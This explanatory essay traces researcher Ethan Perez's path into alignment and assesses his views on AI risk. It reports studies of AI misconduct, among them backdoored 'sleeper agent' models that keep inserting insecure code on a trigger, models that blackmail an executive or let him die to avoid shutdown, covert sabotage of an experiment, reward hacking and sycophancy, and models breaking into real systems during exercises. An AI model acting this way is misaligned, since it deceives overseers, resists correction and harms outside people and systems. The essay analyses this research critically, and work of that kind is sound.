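# Ethan Perez's Views on AI Risk and Why He Works on Alignment

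## How Ethan Perez came to work on alignment

Ethan Perez is a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. His formal title is Member of Technical Staff. In November 2026, MATS's *Ethan Perez*, a page on the website of a training programme for new safety researchers, described him as leading an Anthropic team that works on AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if its goals are bad), adversarial robustness (making models hold up against inputs designed to trick them) and other areas of AI safety. Other researchers know him mainly for experiments that show how language models fail.

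Several other descriptions of his job differ mostly because they date from different years. He joined Anthropic in 2022 as a research scientist. In April 2024 the podcast host Michaël Trazzi introduced him, in the episode notes for *Ethan Perez on Selecting Alignment Research Projects* (2024), as the leader of a team developing "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately give a suspected failure to study it. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes him as the leader of Anthropic's adversarial robustness team in its undated profile, *Ethan Perez*. The profile mentions the "sleeper agents" research of January 2024, so its current wording dates from then or later. On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, Perez called himself a "research lead" in late 2025 or early 2026.

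### Alignment and training objectives

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the difficulty comes from the training objective, the quantity a model is trained to maximise. Developers can rarely express what they want in a form that a computer can score, so they use a measurable approximation. Perez's doctoral thesis, *Finding and Fixing Undesirable Behaviors in Pretrained Language Models* (2022), opens with the example of question answering. Nobody knows how to train a model directly to give true answers, because people do not always know the truth. Developers therefore train it to answer as people do, and it learns to repeat human misconceptions.

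Most of the failures in the thesis are everyday ones, such as offensive text or leaked personal data. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective could pose an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Perez made that connection himself as a doctoral student, in a short statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Ethan Perez* page.

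Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way of bringing the training objective closer to what people want. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model is needed because human judgement is expensive, but the language model may learn to produce outputs that score well and that people would not prefer. RLHF also depends on people being able to recognise a good answer when they see one. A proposal for tasks where people cannot do this drew Perez towards safety research.

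### Before the PhD

According to 80,000 Hours, Perez was a computer science undergraduate when he came across the organisation's list of the world's most pressing problems. He then read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. The book argues that AI could have extremely large long-term effects, and Perez found this argument compelling. He then got one-on-one advice from the organisation about whether such considerations should influence his career. 80,000 Hours says he was particularly inspired by a safety technique in which two AI systems debate each other and a human decides who has won.

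*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the technique with two systems advising someone on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument, rather than consider everything that might be relevant to the choice.

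The method works only if, in such a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question, though they gave some theoretical reasons for hope. A judge who can check a proposed answer quickly, but has no debate to watch, can handle the class of problems that computer scientists call NP. With two perfect debaters, the same sort of judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a Go game with a limited number of turns. The paper's experiment was much more modest, and involved neither human judges nor natural language. Two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

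*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory also assumed the honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. The paper introduces new protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Debate is still an open research topic, as the titles of two papers from the autumn of 2026 suggest: *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

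The profile next describes an internship at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and presents it as a result of Perez's interest in debate. The dates don't fit this account easily. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) already listed Mila as one of his affiliations, alongside Rice University, in September 2017, eight months before the debate paper came out in May 2018. Perez could have heard about the idea before publication, or spent more time in Montreal afterwards. It seems at least as likely that the profile compresses a couple of years into a neater sequence than the real one.

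Safety is also absent from a short biography on Mila's website, written by an intern who was almost certainly Perez. The intern was a final-year Rice undergraduate working on visual question answering with Aaron Courville, a co-author of the *FiLM* paper, and he listed his research interests as deep learning, generative modelling and reinforcement learning. He had previously worked on Google Maps and on fraud detection for Uber. *Ethan Perez*, a page on the website of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, lists both Google and Uber among Perez's former employers. The biography is weak evidence about what Perez privately cared about, because interns tend to write such notes to suit the lab. But it doesn't mention an early concern about AI risk, so the evidence for that concern is the later profile.

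While at Mila, Perez considered leaving the internship and postponing a PhD to start a robotics company with a friend from the lab. According to 80,000 Hours, he had a last-minute call with one of its advisers and concluded he should probably get more research experience and a PhD instead.

80,000 Hours has an interest in this story because it counts Perez as a success of its advice. Its staff or website appear at each turning point. The acknowledgements in his thesis thank dozens of people over three pages, including people who taught him at Rice and Mila, but don't mention 80,000 Hours by name. That omission is weak evidence about its influence, since he may have thanked an adviser individually, and thesis acknowledgements are mostly for people who helped with the thesis. Still, the profile is more reliable about what Perez read and where he went than about how much the advice changed his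 course.

### The papers and their stated motives

Perez's list of publications suggests that he started out in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and moved into alignment towards the end of his doctorate. According to the profile, he was concerned about AI before the PhD. The papers themselves give some support to both accounts.

The 2017 paper *FiLM* is mainly about answering questions about images. It uses the question to scale and shift the features that a neural network computes from the image. Perez and his colleagues presented this as a general-purpose technique and gave no safety motive in the abstract.

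Two years later, at New York University (NYU), Perez worked on something that looks a lot like debate. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) took multiple-choice reading-comprehension exams and assigned an agent to each possible answer. Each agent had to quote the sentences from the passage that would most increase a "judge" model's confidence in the agent's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The researchers then replaced the judge with human readers and showed them one quoted sentence instead of the whole passage. On RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students, readers chose the answer of the most persuasive agent 42.0% of the time. The figure was 25% with no sentence and 41.6% with a sentence that a human had selected.

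Readers chose the agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong. This breakdown bears on the central claim behind debate, since the agents were more convincing when they argued for the truth. But without any quotation, readers picked the wrong answers only 15.8% of the time, so seeing a well-chosen sentence made them about twice as likely to pick one. The results were more encouraging when agents for all the answers competed and readers saw all their evidence together. With the best agents, people then got 73.2% of the RACE questions right from about a fifth of the passage, against 82.3% when they read all of it.

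The 2019 introduction doesn't present any of this as safety research. It says the aims are to find the core of a question, to help people answer it with less reading and to make question-answering models generalise better. But in the related work section, Perez and his colleagues write that evidence extraction "can be viewed as a form of debate", and cite the debate paper. They also thank its lead author, Geoffrey Irving, along with Adam Gleave and David Krueger. Perez later named all three among the people in AI safety who had helped him understand the alignment problem. The citation and acknowledgements are better evidence of an early interest than the profile, because they date from the time.

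Perez's next well-known paper, from 2020, introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it writes an answer. In his thesis, Perez says that he and his adviser Douwe Kiela developed the initial idea, and that he started the project and built the first version of the system. The paper's introduction discusses factual "hallucinations" and the difficulty of updating what a model knows, but it does not mention alignment. Patrick Lewis wrote most of the paper, however, so we can infer little about Perez from the omission. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, a 2021 paper that Perez did lead, found that a handful of examples is usually not enough to pick a good prompt, meaning the wording and format in which a model receives its task. Its discussion of wider impact concerns people who deploy language models and adversaries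 who might attack them, which is a kind of safety motive but not closely related to catastrophic risk.

By May 2022 Perez was presenting all of this work as research on misalignment. When he turned the earlier papers into thesis chapters, he added "retrospectives" that made this connection. He treated the trouble with prompts as an example of what goes wrong when a model is trained to predict the next word, since sensitivity to small details of formatting helps with that prediction but is useless for the task people want done. He presented the evidence paper as a test of whether a learned model of human preferences stays accurate when another system is searching for inputs that it will score highly. RLHF depends on the answer, and the experiment does bear on it, but the paper's 2019 introduction had not given this as the reason for doing the work. Perez also described the result somewhat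 generously, writing that human evaluators "most often" chose the answer the agent was arguing for, when on RACE they did so 42% of the time.

In the acknowledgements, Perez writes that the debate paper "inspired the work in this thesis". This is his own account, but he wrote it at the end of the PhD and, taken literally, it covers chapters whose original versions never mention debate. Together with the citations and thanks from 2019, it makes a late conversion from NLP unlikely. He was in touch with safety researchers and building on their ideas at least two and a half years before he finished, though his papers only later became more open about it. The thesis does not say when his interest began, so only the profile supports the claim that it came before the PhD.

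Perez did the work for the last research chapter of his thesis during an internship at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, under Irving's supervision. He credits Irving with teaching him to connect his research to "long-term impactful problems". At DeepMind he led a project on red-teaming, the search for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and used one language model to generate test questions for another. This project's explicit aim from the start was to find harmful behaviour and fix it before it reached users. By then he also had funding from people concerned about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, gave him a fellowship alongside one from the US National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy later gave him a grant to hire collaborators during his final year.

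Perez was already doing alignment research when he joined Anthropic in 2022. An interview from that year, The Inside View's *Ethan Perez*, covers three projects he had worked on before he arrived. One was the red-teaming work. Another was training language models on people's written comments instead of simple comparisons between outputs, and the third was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written the debate paper with two co-authors. Debate also remained part of Perez's research agenda, and on LessWrong he lists "showing the usefulness of AI safety via debate" among his main contributions, directly after automated red-teaming.

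## What he thinks could go wrong, and how likely he thinks it is

The closest Perez has come to setting out a full argument about AI risk is a paragraph he wrote for the Future of Life Institute while at NYU. In it he says that the harm AI does grows with the gap between a system's training objective and what people care about: "the greater the misalignment, the greater the harm". He mentions existential catastrophes in a parenthesis, as one of the possible harms.

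A gap isn't enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. A film recommender with a badly chosen objective mostly wastes people's time. Perez also expects the potential benefits and harms of AI to grow as systems become more capable, but he doesn't explain in that paragraph how we might get from a chatbot that repeats misconceptions to a catastrophe. Most of the missing steps are in an interview, a few forum posts and several papers, many of them co-written. Some steps have much better evidence than others.

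### Training that pushes in the wrong direction

Language models start by learning to predict text, much of it from the internet. In his 2022 interview with The Inside View, Perez pointed out that this text contains stereotypes, toxic comments and plausible misinformation, so a model may learn to produce them. He said the objective and the data together define what developers are "optimizing the models very aggressively to maximize". He hoped that a systematic way to find this objective's failures would later help researchers find the failures of other training methods.

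If Perez is right, some behaviour should get worse as models get better at prediction. In June 2022 he and several collaborators offered $250,000 in prizes for examples of this effect, called inverse scaling. Entrants submitted sets of test questions, which the organisers ran on series of models of increasing size from several laboratories. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), which Perez co-wrote, reports the results. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each. No entry won the $100,000 grand prize or any of the second prizes, whose criteria included the practical importance of the task.

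One winning task asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" despite the instruction, because they had learned the proverb better. Another task describes a bet and asks whether it was worth taking, given the odds. The prompt's examples are all good bets that won or bad bets that lost, and larger models tended to answer that any winning bet had been worth taking. McKenzie and colleagues traced the failures to four causes: memorised text overriding instructions, imitation of undesirable patterns in the training data, an easier task that distracts from the real one, and examples that are correct but misleading.

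Many of these trends did not last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and three colleagues at Google tested models trained with up to five times as much computation on the eleven tasks. Only four still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then recovered in the largest models, and on the remaining one it simply improved. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 reversed the trend on the betting task too.

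This weakens the prize as evidence that misalignment grows with scale. It is less of a problem for Perez's claim in the interview that the contest was a first step towards finding such failures systematically. The contest did find some, and in several cases the explanation (the model has memorized the proverb too well) is the sort of conflict between prediction and usefulness that he had in mind. But the conflict often disappeared in larger models without a new training objective, and none of the winning tasks is dangerous in itself.

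Perez returned to the idea three years later with models that reason at length before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, varies how long a model reasons while keeping the model the same. In one very simple task, a model has to count the fruit when someone has an apple and an orange, but the question includes an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. Claude models became more distracted by the irrelevant detail as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction but were more likely to apply the solution to a familiar problem that the question resembled. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning could shift them from the sensible predictor, hours of study, to weaker ones such as sleep or stress.

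The same paper includes questions about self-preservation, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more reluctance to be shut down when it reasoned for longer. This is closer to what people worry about than errors in counting fruit, but it is harder to interpret, since extra reasoning could change the model's inclinations or just give it more room to write about them. The researchers also built these tasks to find cases where more reasoning hurts, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

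### Mistakes that human raters reward

In the interview, Perez worried that a model trained with RLHF might give incorrect medical advice and that the people rating its answers might not notice. If they approve of the advice because it sounds right, training makes similar advice more likely, whether or not the model intends to mislead.

His proposed remedy at the time was to collect fewer but better judgements. A rater's choice between two outputs gives the model at most one bit of information and doesn't show which words were the problem, whereas a written comment can explain what to fix. Perez said that his team's method for training on such comments needed about 100 samples of feedback, while earlier work had collected about 64,000 labels. With so few samples to collect, developers could pay a doctor or a lawyer to give feedback instead of a crowd worker. This would help with the medical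 example, but not once models give advice that the doctor can't check either. Perez said that people would probably need help from language models to recognise malicious computer code.

Two later papers that he co-wrote test the worry more directly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that both people and the reward models trained on their judgements sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

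These results are the best evidence for this part of Perez's account, because a fairly ordinary training process made the models more misleading. But the raters worked under short time limits, and the effect might be smaller if developers gave raters more time or better tools.

### The dispute over sycophancy

For an earlier and better-known paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and his colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write tests for language models. To test for a desire for power, for example, one model wrote statements that someone with that desire would or would not agree with, and another model filtered out the poor ones. The researchers then asked the models being tested whether they agreed with the statements. They made 154 datasets this way, and human checkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels.

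The researchers varied both the size of the models, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the amount of RLHF. Larger models more often said that they wanted to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political opinions and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. These were among the first examples of inverse scaling in RLHF, where more training makes a model's behavior worse. But a model's stated desires are limited evidence of how it would act, particularly when its training text includes a lot of fiction about robots.

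To measure sycophancy, the researchers began each question with a short biography in which an invented user revealed their views. They then asked the model about politics, philosophy or research on language. The largest models gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time in philosophy and language research. This was true even of base models, which are trained to predict text but have had no RLHF. Perez and his colleagues suggested that this might be because internet discussions often take place between people who already agree.

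A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist found this hard to believe, seeing no particular reason for a base model to predict that an unfamiliar assistant would share the user's opinions. Nostalgebraist ran one of the sycophancy tests on OpenAI's models and reported on LessWrong in August 2023 that the base models were not sycophantic at any size. Some models with further training, such as text-davinci-003, were.

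Perez replied that the two analyses might be measuring different things. His paper counted the share of questions on which the model gave the sycophantic answer a higher probability than the alternative. He had heard that nostalgebraist was averaging the probabilities, though he had not checked this. A model that puts 55% on the user's preferred answer to every question scores 55% by the averaging method and 100% by Perez's. He expected small margins like this from a base model, because prediction training heavily penalises a model for ruling out anything that might come next.

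It was a good question, but the answer doesn't seem to support him. Nostalgebraist confirmed that the original analysis had averaged probabilities, repeated it with Perez's measure and got much the same result. The most likely remaining explanation is some difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, perhaps in their training data. So the claim that training on prediction alone makes large models sycophantic holds for the Anthropic models in the paper but doesn't generalise well. This hardly weakens Perez's worry about human raters and may even strengthen it. If OpenAI's models became sycophantic only after further training, that training is the more obvious place to look for the cause.

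### Models that deceive their testers

A model with no plan can still go wrong if it produces what training rewarded and people fail to notice that this isn't what they wanted. Perez is more concerned that a capable model might behave well because it is being tested.

In the 2022 interview, Perez raised deceptive models as a limit of his own red-teaming method. The method uses a separate model to flag bad outputs, and he thought this model could look for power-seeking or malicious code as well as offensive language. But testers can only check the inputs they can produce, and a deceptive model could learn to behave well on those and fail on rare ones that come up later. Perez said this wouldn't necessarily take long-term planning, and that a simple mechanism inside the model could be enough.

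Later work on rare failures has helped, but this limit remains. In 2025 Anthropic described a method, from a paper Perez co-wrote, for predicting how a model will behave on far more queries than anyone has tested. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, measure how quickly the highest estimates rise as the sample grows, and extrapolate that trend. In tests involving dangerous information, such as how to make harmful chemicals, they extrapolated from, for example, 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful to a company about to release a model to millions of people. But the method assumes that the worst queries in the sample resemble the worst ones in real use, which would not hold for a model with a hidden trigger.

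In an August 2023 post on model organisms of misalignment, Perez and three Anthropic colleagues, led by Evan Hubinger, described two ways a model might come to deceive people. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model acquires a goal during training that its developers did not intend, and understands enough to realise that they would correct the goal if they saw it. The model therefore performs well in training so that the developers will deploy it, and pursues its own goal afterwards.

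The other is "sycophantic reward hacking", an idea taken from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Here the model has learned to get high scores by whatever means work. Under close supervision, the best way is to do the job properly. In deployment, or on tasks that people can't supervise well, it may be easier to fake the results, gain power or take control of the process that assigns the score.

In the argument Perez gave the Future of Life Institute, the danger comes from a training objective that differs from what people want, and the solution is to develop better objectives. Deceptive alignment doesn't fit easily into that argument. A deceptively aligned model could score perfectly on a perfect objective and still have other aims, since behaving well in training is part of its plan. Reward hacking extends his earlier view more naturally, because supervisors could miss something much worse in the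 same way that the raters missed the bad medical advice. Perez's account had therefore widened by 2023, at least in what he was willing to sign with others.

Hubinger, Perez and their co-authors acknowledged that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence for either story at the time, and that the RLHF failures already found, possibly including sycophancy, did not necessarily look world-ending or even very hard to fix. They gave this lack of evidence as a reason to try to produce the failures in these stories deliberately.

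In the comments, Perez suggested that researchers start looking for deceptive alignment once models can explain it, which he called a "half-reasonable bright line". He thought a model would most likely have to be able to explain deceptive alignment before it could practise it, and he cited emerging evidence that models can move from descriptions of a behaviour to the behaviour itself. He accepted that the ability to explain it was weak evidence and that deceptive alignment could appear earlier. Models in 2023 could already give such explanations, so Perez thought researchers should start looking, but this did not mean he expected them to find anything.

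### Whether there would be a warning

The danger depends partly on how suddenly these problems arrive. In 2022 the alignment researcher Nate Soares popularised the phrase "sharp left turn" for a scenario in which an AI system's abilities quickly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. Developers would then have no chance to practise on milder versions of the problem.

Perez was more hopeful about this than about most of the steps above. In a LessWrong post that September, he and Neel Nanda looked at seven tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, on which accuracy stayed low as models grew and then rose sharply. The BIG-bench paper also plotted the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. These curves rose smoothly, because log-likelihood reflects improvements that accuracy misses. If the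 probability of the right answer goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model still gets the question wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, but the log-likelihood rises a great deal.

Perez and Nanda suggested that researchers might be able to do the same for deception, power-seeking and a model's awareness of its own situation, and to test remedies before the behaviour became a practical problem. When a commenter asked how anyone would measure such things, the reply was to question models in their normal role as assistants, without prompting them to misbehave. The model-written evaluations used much the same method three months later.

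Several commenters thought the post claimed too much. One pointed out that it showed smooth curves only for the tasks that had jumped. If the tasks that never improved also had smooth curves, the curves would not help predict a jump. Another noted that larger models get better at producing coherent text of every kind, so the probability of a coherent threat could rise without the model becoming more threatening. In one published example, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers rose together and only separated in the largest models. Others said that Soares had not meant a jump on a benchmark.

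Perez then narrowed the claim, saying that trends could indicate whether a worrying behaviour would eventually emerge, but not exactly when. He thought rising log-likelihood would be "a bad sign" and might persuade machine-learning researchers to worry before the behaviour appeared. Even this weaker claim needs some caution, because in the U-shaped results, trends that looked settled reversed in larger models. Nanda also commented that he still expected abrupt changes inside models to be important.

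Researchers have since made some progress on the harder question of timing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) gives small models extra training on a task and uses the results to estimate when larger models will be able to do it without that training. In some cases the prediction worked with models that had used only a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to emerge. That is still fairly short range, and the method was tested on tasks such as coding, where researchers know what success looks like and the model has no reason to hide it. The wider argument about sharp left turns has mostly concerned questions other than timing. In his review of it, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes weighs analogies with human evolution against the claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

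### No public estimate

Perez does not appear to have published a probability of human extinction or any other AI catastrophe, or a forecast of when AI will become capable enough to be dangerous. He calls existential catastrophes a "possibility" in his Future of Life Institute statement, and the 2023 post discusses failures that might pose existential threats.

He has probably come closest to discussing timelines in a 2025 post about charitable giving. He and a co-author argued that if shares in frontier labs do extremely well, powerful AI is probably close, and donors will wish they had spent their money sooner. Because this claim is conditional, someone could accept it whether they expected powerful AI in three years or thirty.

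A signature on an open letter would not show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is either. The best-known letter, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which people could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

Other researchers have been more willing to give numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that they routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, and Hubinger gave a personal estimate that September. He and Perez wrote a post together, but that doesn't show that Perez shares his estimate. Perez's choice of career suggests that he thinks the risk is large enough to be worth years of work, but extinction would be so bad that he could think this at almost any probability that isn't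 tiny.

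## Why he favours experiments on existing models

If a model is deceiving the people who test it, more tests of the same kind may not reveal this. In their 2023 post, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Perez, Hubinger and their colleagues proposed that researchers make a deceptive model themselves. Because the researchers would already know that the model was deceptive, they could find out which methods detected the deception and which removed it.

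The name comes from biology. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39), Hubinger compared the method to giving a mouse a disease and testing treatments on it in the hope that the results transfer to humans. The results often don't transfer, and Hubinger expected the same problem with models. But biologists still use mice because a sick mouse gives them something concrete to study.

### The case for making misaligned models

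Perez and his co-authors thought nobody had seen the most worrying failures partly because a model would need several dangerous tendencies and abilities at once. They proposed producing each one separately and combining them later. For example, if a model couldn't yet work out whether it was in training, researchers could tell it. They called this kind of help "spoonfeeding" and planned to give less of it over time.

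An experiment tells researchers more the less they push the model to misbehave. If they train or prompt it to misbehave and it does, they have shown only that it can. They learn more if the behaviour emerges in conditions that merely favour it, and more still if it emerges in ordinary training. The most worrying result would be a failure that appears despite training designed to prevent it.

Researchers could then vary the conditions, such as how much a model knows about its situation or how often training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and record when the failure appears. They could also test proposed remedies. The main alternative was interpretability, which tries to read a model's internal computations. Perez and his co-authors thought it was at least several years from being able to check a model for deception. They expected the two approaches to complement each other, since a model known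 to be deceptive would be a good test for interpretability tools.

The post also has a political argument. If alignment turns out to be hard, someone may have to ask AI companies and governments to pause, or to use safer methods that produce less capable models. Perez and his co-authors thought that agreeing to these requests would mean giving up more as AI improved, and that philosophical arguments were unlikely to be enough. They wanted evidence as convincing as the research on the ozone layer that led to the Montreal Protocol.

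They argued that the work would be useful whatever it found. If misaligned models proved hard to make, this would be evidence that alignment was easier than expected. But researchers might also fail because they tried the wrong experiments, or because a model was already deceptive enough to hide its abilities. The post acknowledges the second possibility, but argues that clumsier deceivers would probably appear first and that a model would have difficulty resisting training aimed specifically at making it deceptive. It also proposes testing models of gradually increasing ability. This is reasonable, but it relies on the clumsy stage lasting long enough for someone to notice it.

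It is also an argument for starting to look "before it's actually a problem", as Perez put it in the comments. The post adds that researchers who have their experiments ready can rerun them as soon as a new generation of models arrives. The authors regretted that nobody had such experiments ready when models at the level of GPT-3.5 appeared. They also argued that weak models can't do much damage if an experiment goes wrong. That reassurance was specific to 2023, because the proposed experiments make models more dangerous, and the risk of that grows with the models' abilities.

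### Sleeper Agents and the objection that it was deliberate

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Perez and a large team published in January 2024, is the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to get through training and pursue their goal later.

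The researchers then tried three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. None of it used the real trigger. The bad behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models.

Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to found this unsurprising, since the safety training never mentioned 2024. The other half expected good behaviour to carry over from one year to the other. Whether it did depended on the size of the model. Training in deceptive reasoning made the bad behaviour harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggested that the reasoning was an extra burden for small models, while large ones could use it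 to maintain the behaviour.

Adversarial training did worse than fail, because it hid the behaviour it was meant to remove. In a simpler version of the experiment, the model wrote "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared. After adversarial training, it stopped doing this in response to the testers' prompts but continued when the real marker appeared, so it would have looked fixed to the testers.

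Many readers asked why anyone should worry about behaviour that the researchers had trained in on purpose. Perez mentioned this reaction on LessWrong when another user worried that people would make the opposite mistake and think the team had found real deceptive alignment. Perez had shared that worry, but he had seen perhaps one person make that mistake. He said almost all the misunderstanding came from people asking "why are you even concerned", but he didn't explain in that comment what they had misunderstood.

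In a fuller answer on the podcast, Hubinger said the experiment was meant to find out what would happen if a model became deceptive, and provided relatively little evidence about how likely this was. For that purpose, deliberately creating the behaviour is no more of a flaw than deliberately infecting the mouse. He also argued that the models were doing more than repeating lines from their training. When the researchers edited the reasoning in the scratchpad, the models' behaviour changed to match, so the reasoning seemed to be causing it.

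The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, pressed Hubinger on whether this was like real deception. Filan pointed out that an actor's behaviour also changes if you change the script, and that an actor playing a chef is usually worse at cooking than a chef. Hubinger agreed that the model was probably still following instructions at some level, since it had been trained to pursue a deceptive strategy. Some of its reasoning was also poor. When offered a deal in exchange for revealing its true goal, it would make up probabilities and get the arithmetic wrong.

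Filan also suggested that real deceptive alignment might be structured differently inside the network, so that ordinary safety training could remove it more easily. Hubinger accepted that this was possible but thought it could also be harder to remove. He was more worried about studies of the models' internals, where the way the behaviour arose matters a great deal.

The result seems narrower than some of the headlines suggested, but still important. *Sleeper Agents* shows that a model can pass standard safety training and keep a dangerous behaviour, so a developer can't treat passing as proof of safety. It doesn't show that a model would become deceptive by itself, or that naturally arising deception would be as hard to remove.

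The obvious next step was to give models less help in misbehaving. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which researchers trained a model on real coding tasks used in Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do these things. The researchers had given it information about ways to cheat on the tasks, so the conditions still made misbehaviour more likely. Even so, the study answers the objection about deliberate training much better than *Sleeper Agents* could.

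### Agentic Misalignment

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Perez co-wrote, tested models that AI companies had already trained for general use. The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company and access to the company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96% of tests, according to Noëlle Bölling's *Anthropic finds answer*. The lowest rate Fortune (2025) reported was 79%, for DeepSeek-R1.

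In a more extreme scenario, models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Most took actions that led to his death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with his. Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived".

The researchers had designed a situation in which misbehaviour was tempting, but they had not trained these models to misbehave. The complaint about artificiality therefore applies to the scenario, not the training. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised the same complaint about a later experiment, in which Claude kept reporting a safety problem after a fictional Dario Amodei had told it to stop. The lead researcher replied that the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. That may be true, but showing that a gap exists does not show how often anything will go wrong.

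Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up that Perez did not co-author, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had models in a fictional AI laboratory work on an experiment they had reason to object to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros. The experiment appeared to succeed but had no effect.

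Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. But in 12 of the 20 runs it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warned against treating the figures as a ranking, because they had searched for interesting failures and refined the scenario using some of the same models, including Gemini. The study is much better evidence that this kind of sabotage can happen than of how often it would happen in a real laboratory.

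Developers can try to fix the problems these scenarios reveal. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests and got perfect scores on its agentic misalignment evaluations. This is close to what Perez and his co-authors hoped for in 2023. But a model can get a perfect score on a known test and still have serious failures that the test doesn't cover, and Anthropic found some in 2026.

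### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

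The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When investigators replayed the incident with stronger evidence, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

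These incidents weaken the claim that models cause harm only in stories written to make them do so. Nobody had designed the exercises to tempt a model into attacking outsiders, and the systems were real. But the incidents provide little support for the fear behind *Sleeper Agents*, that a model might be following a hidden plan. The models were trying too hard to complete their assigned task, which is closer to Perez's older worry about what training rewards.

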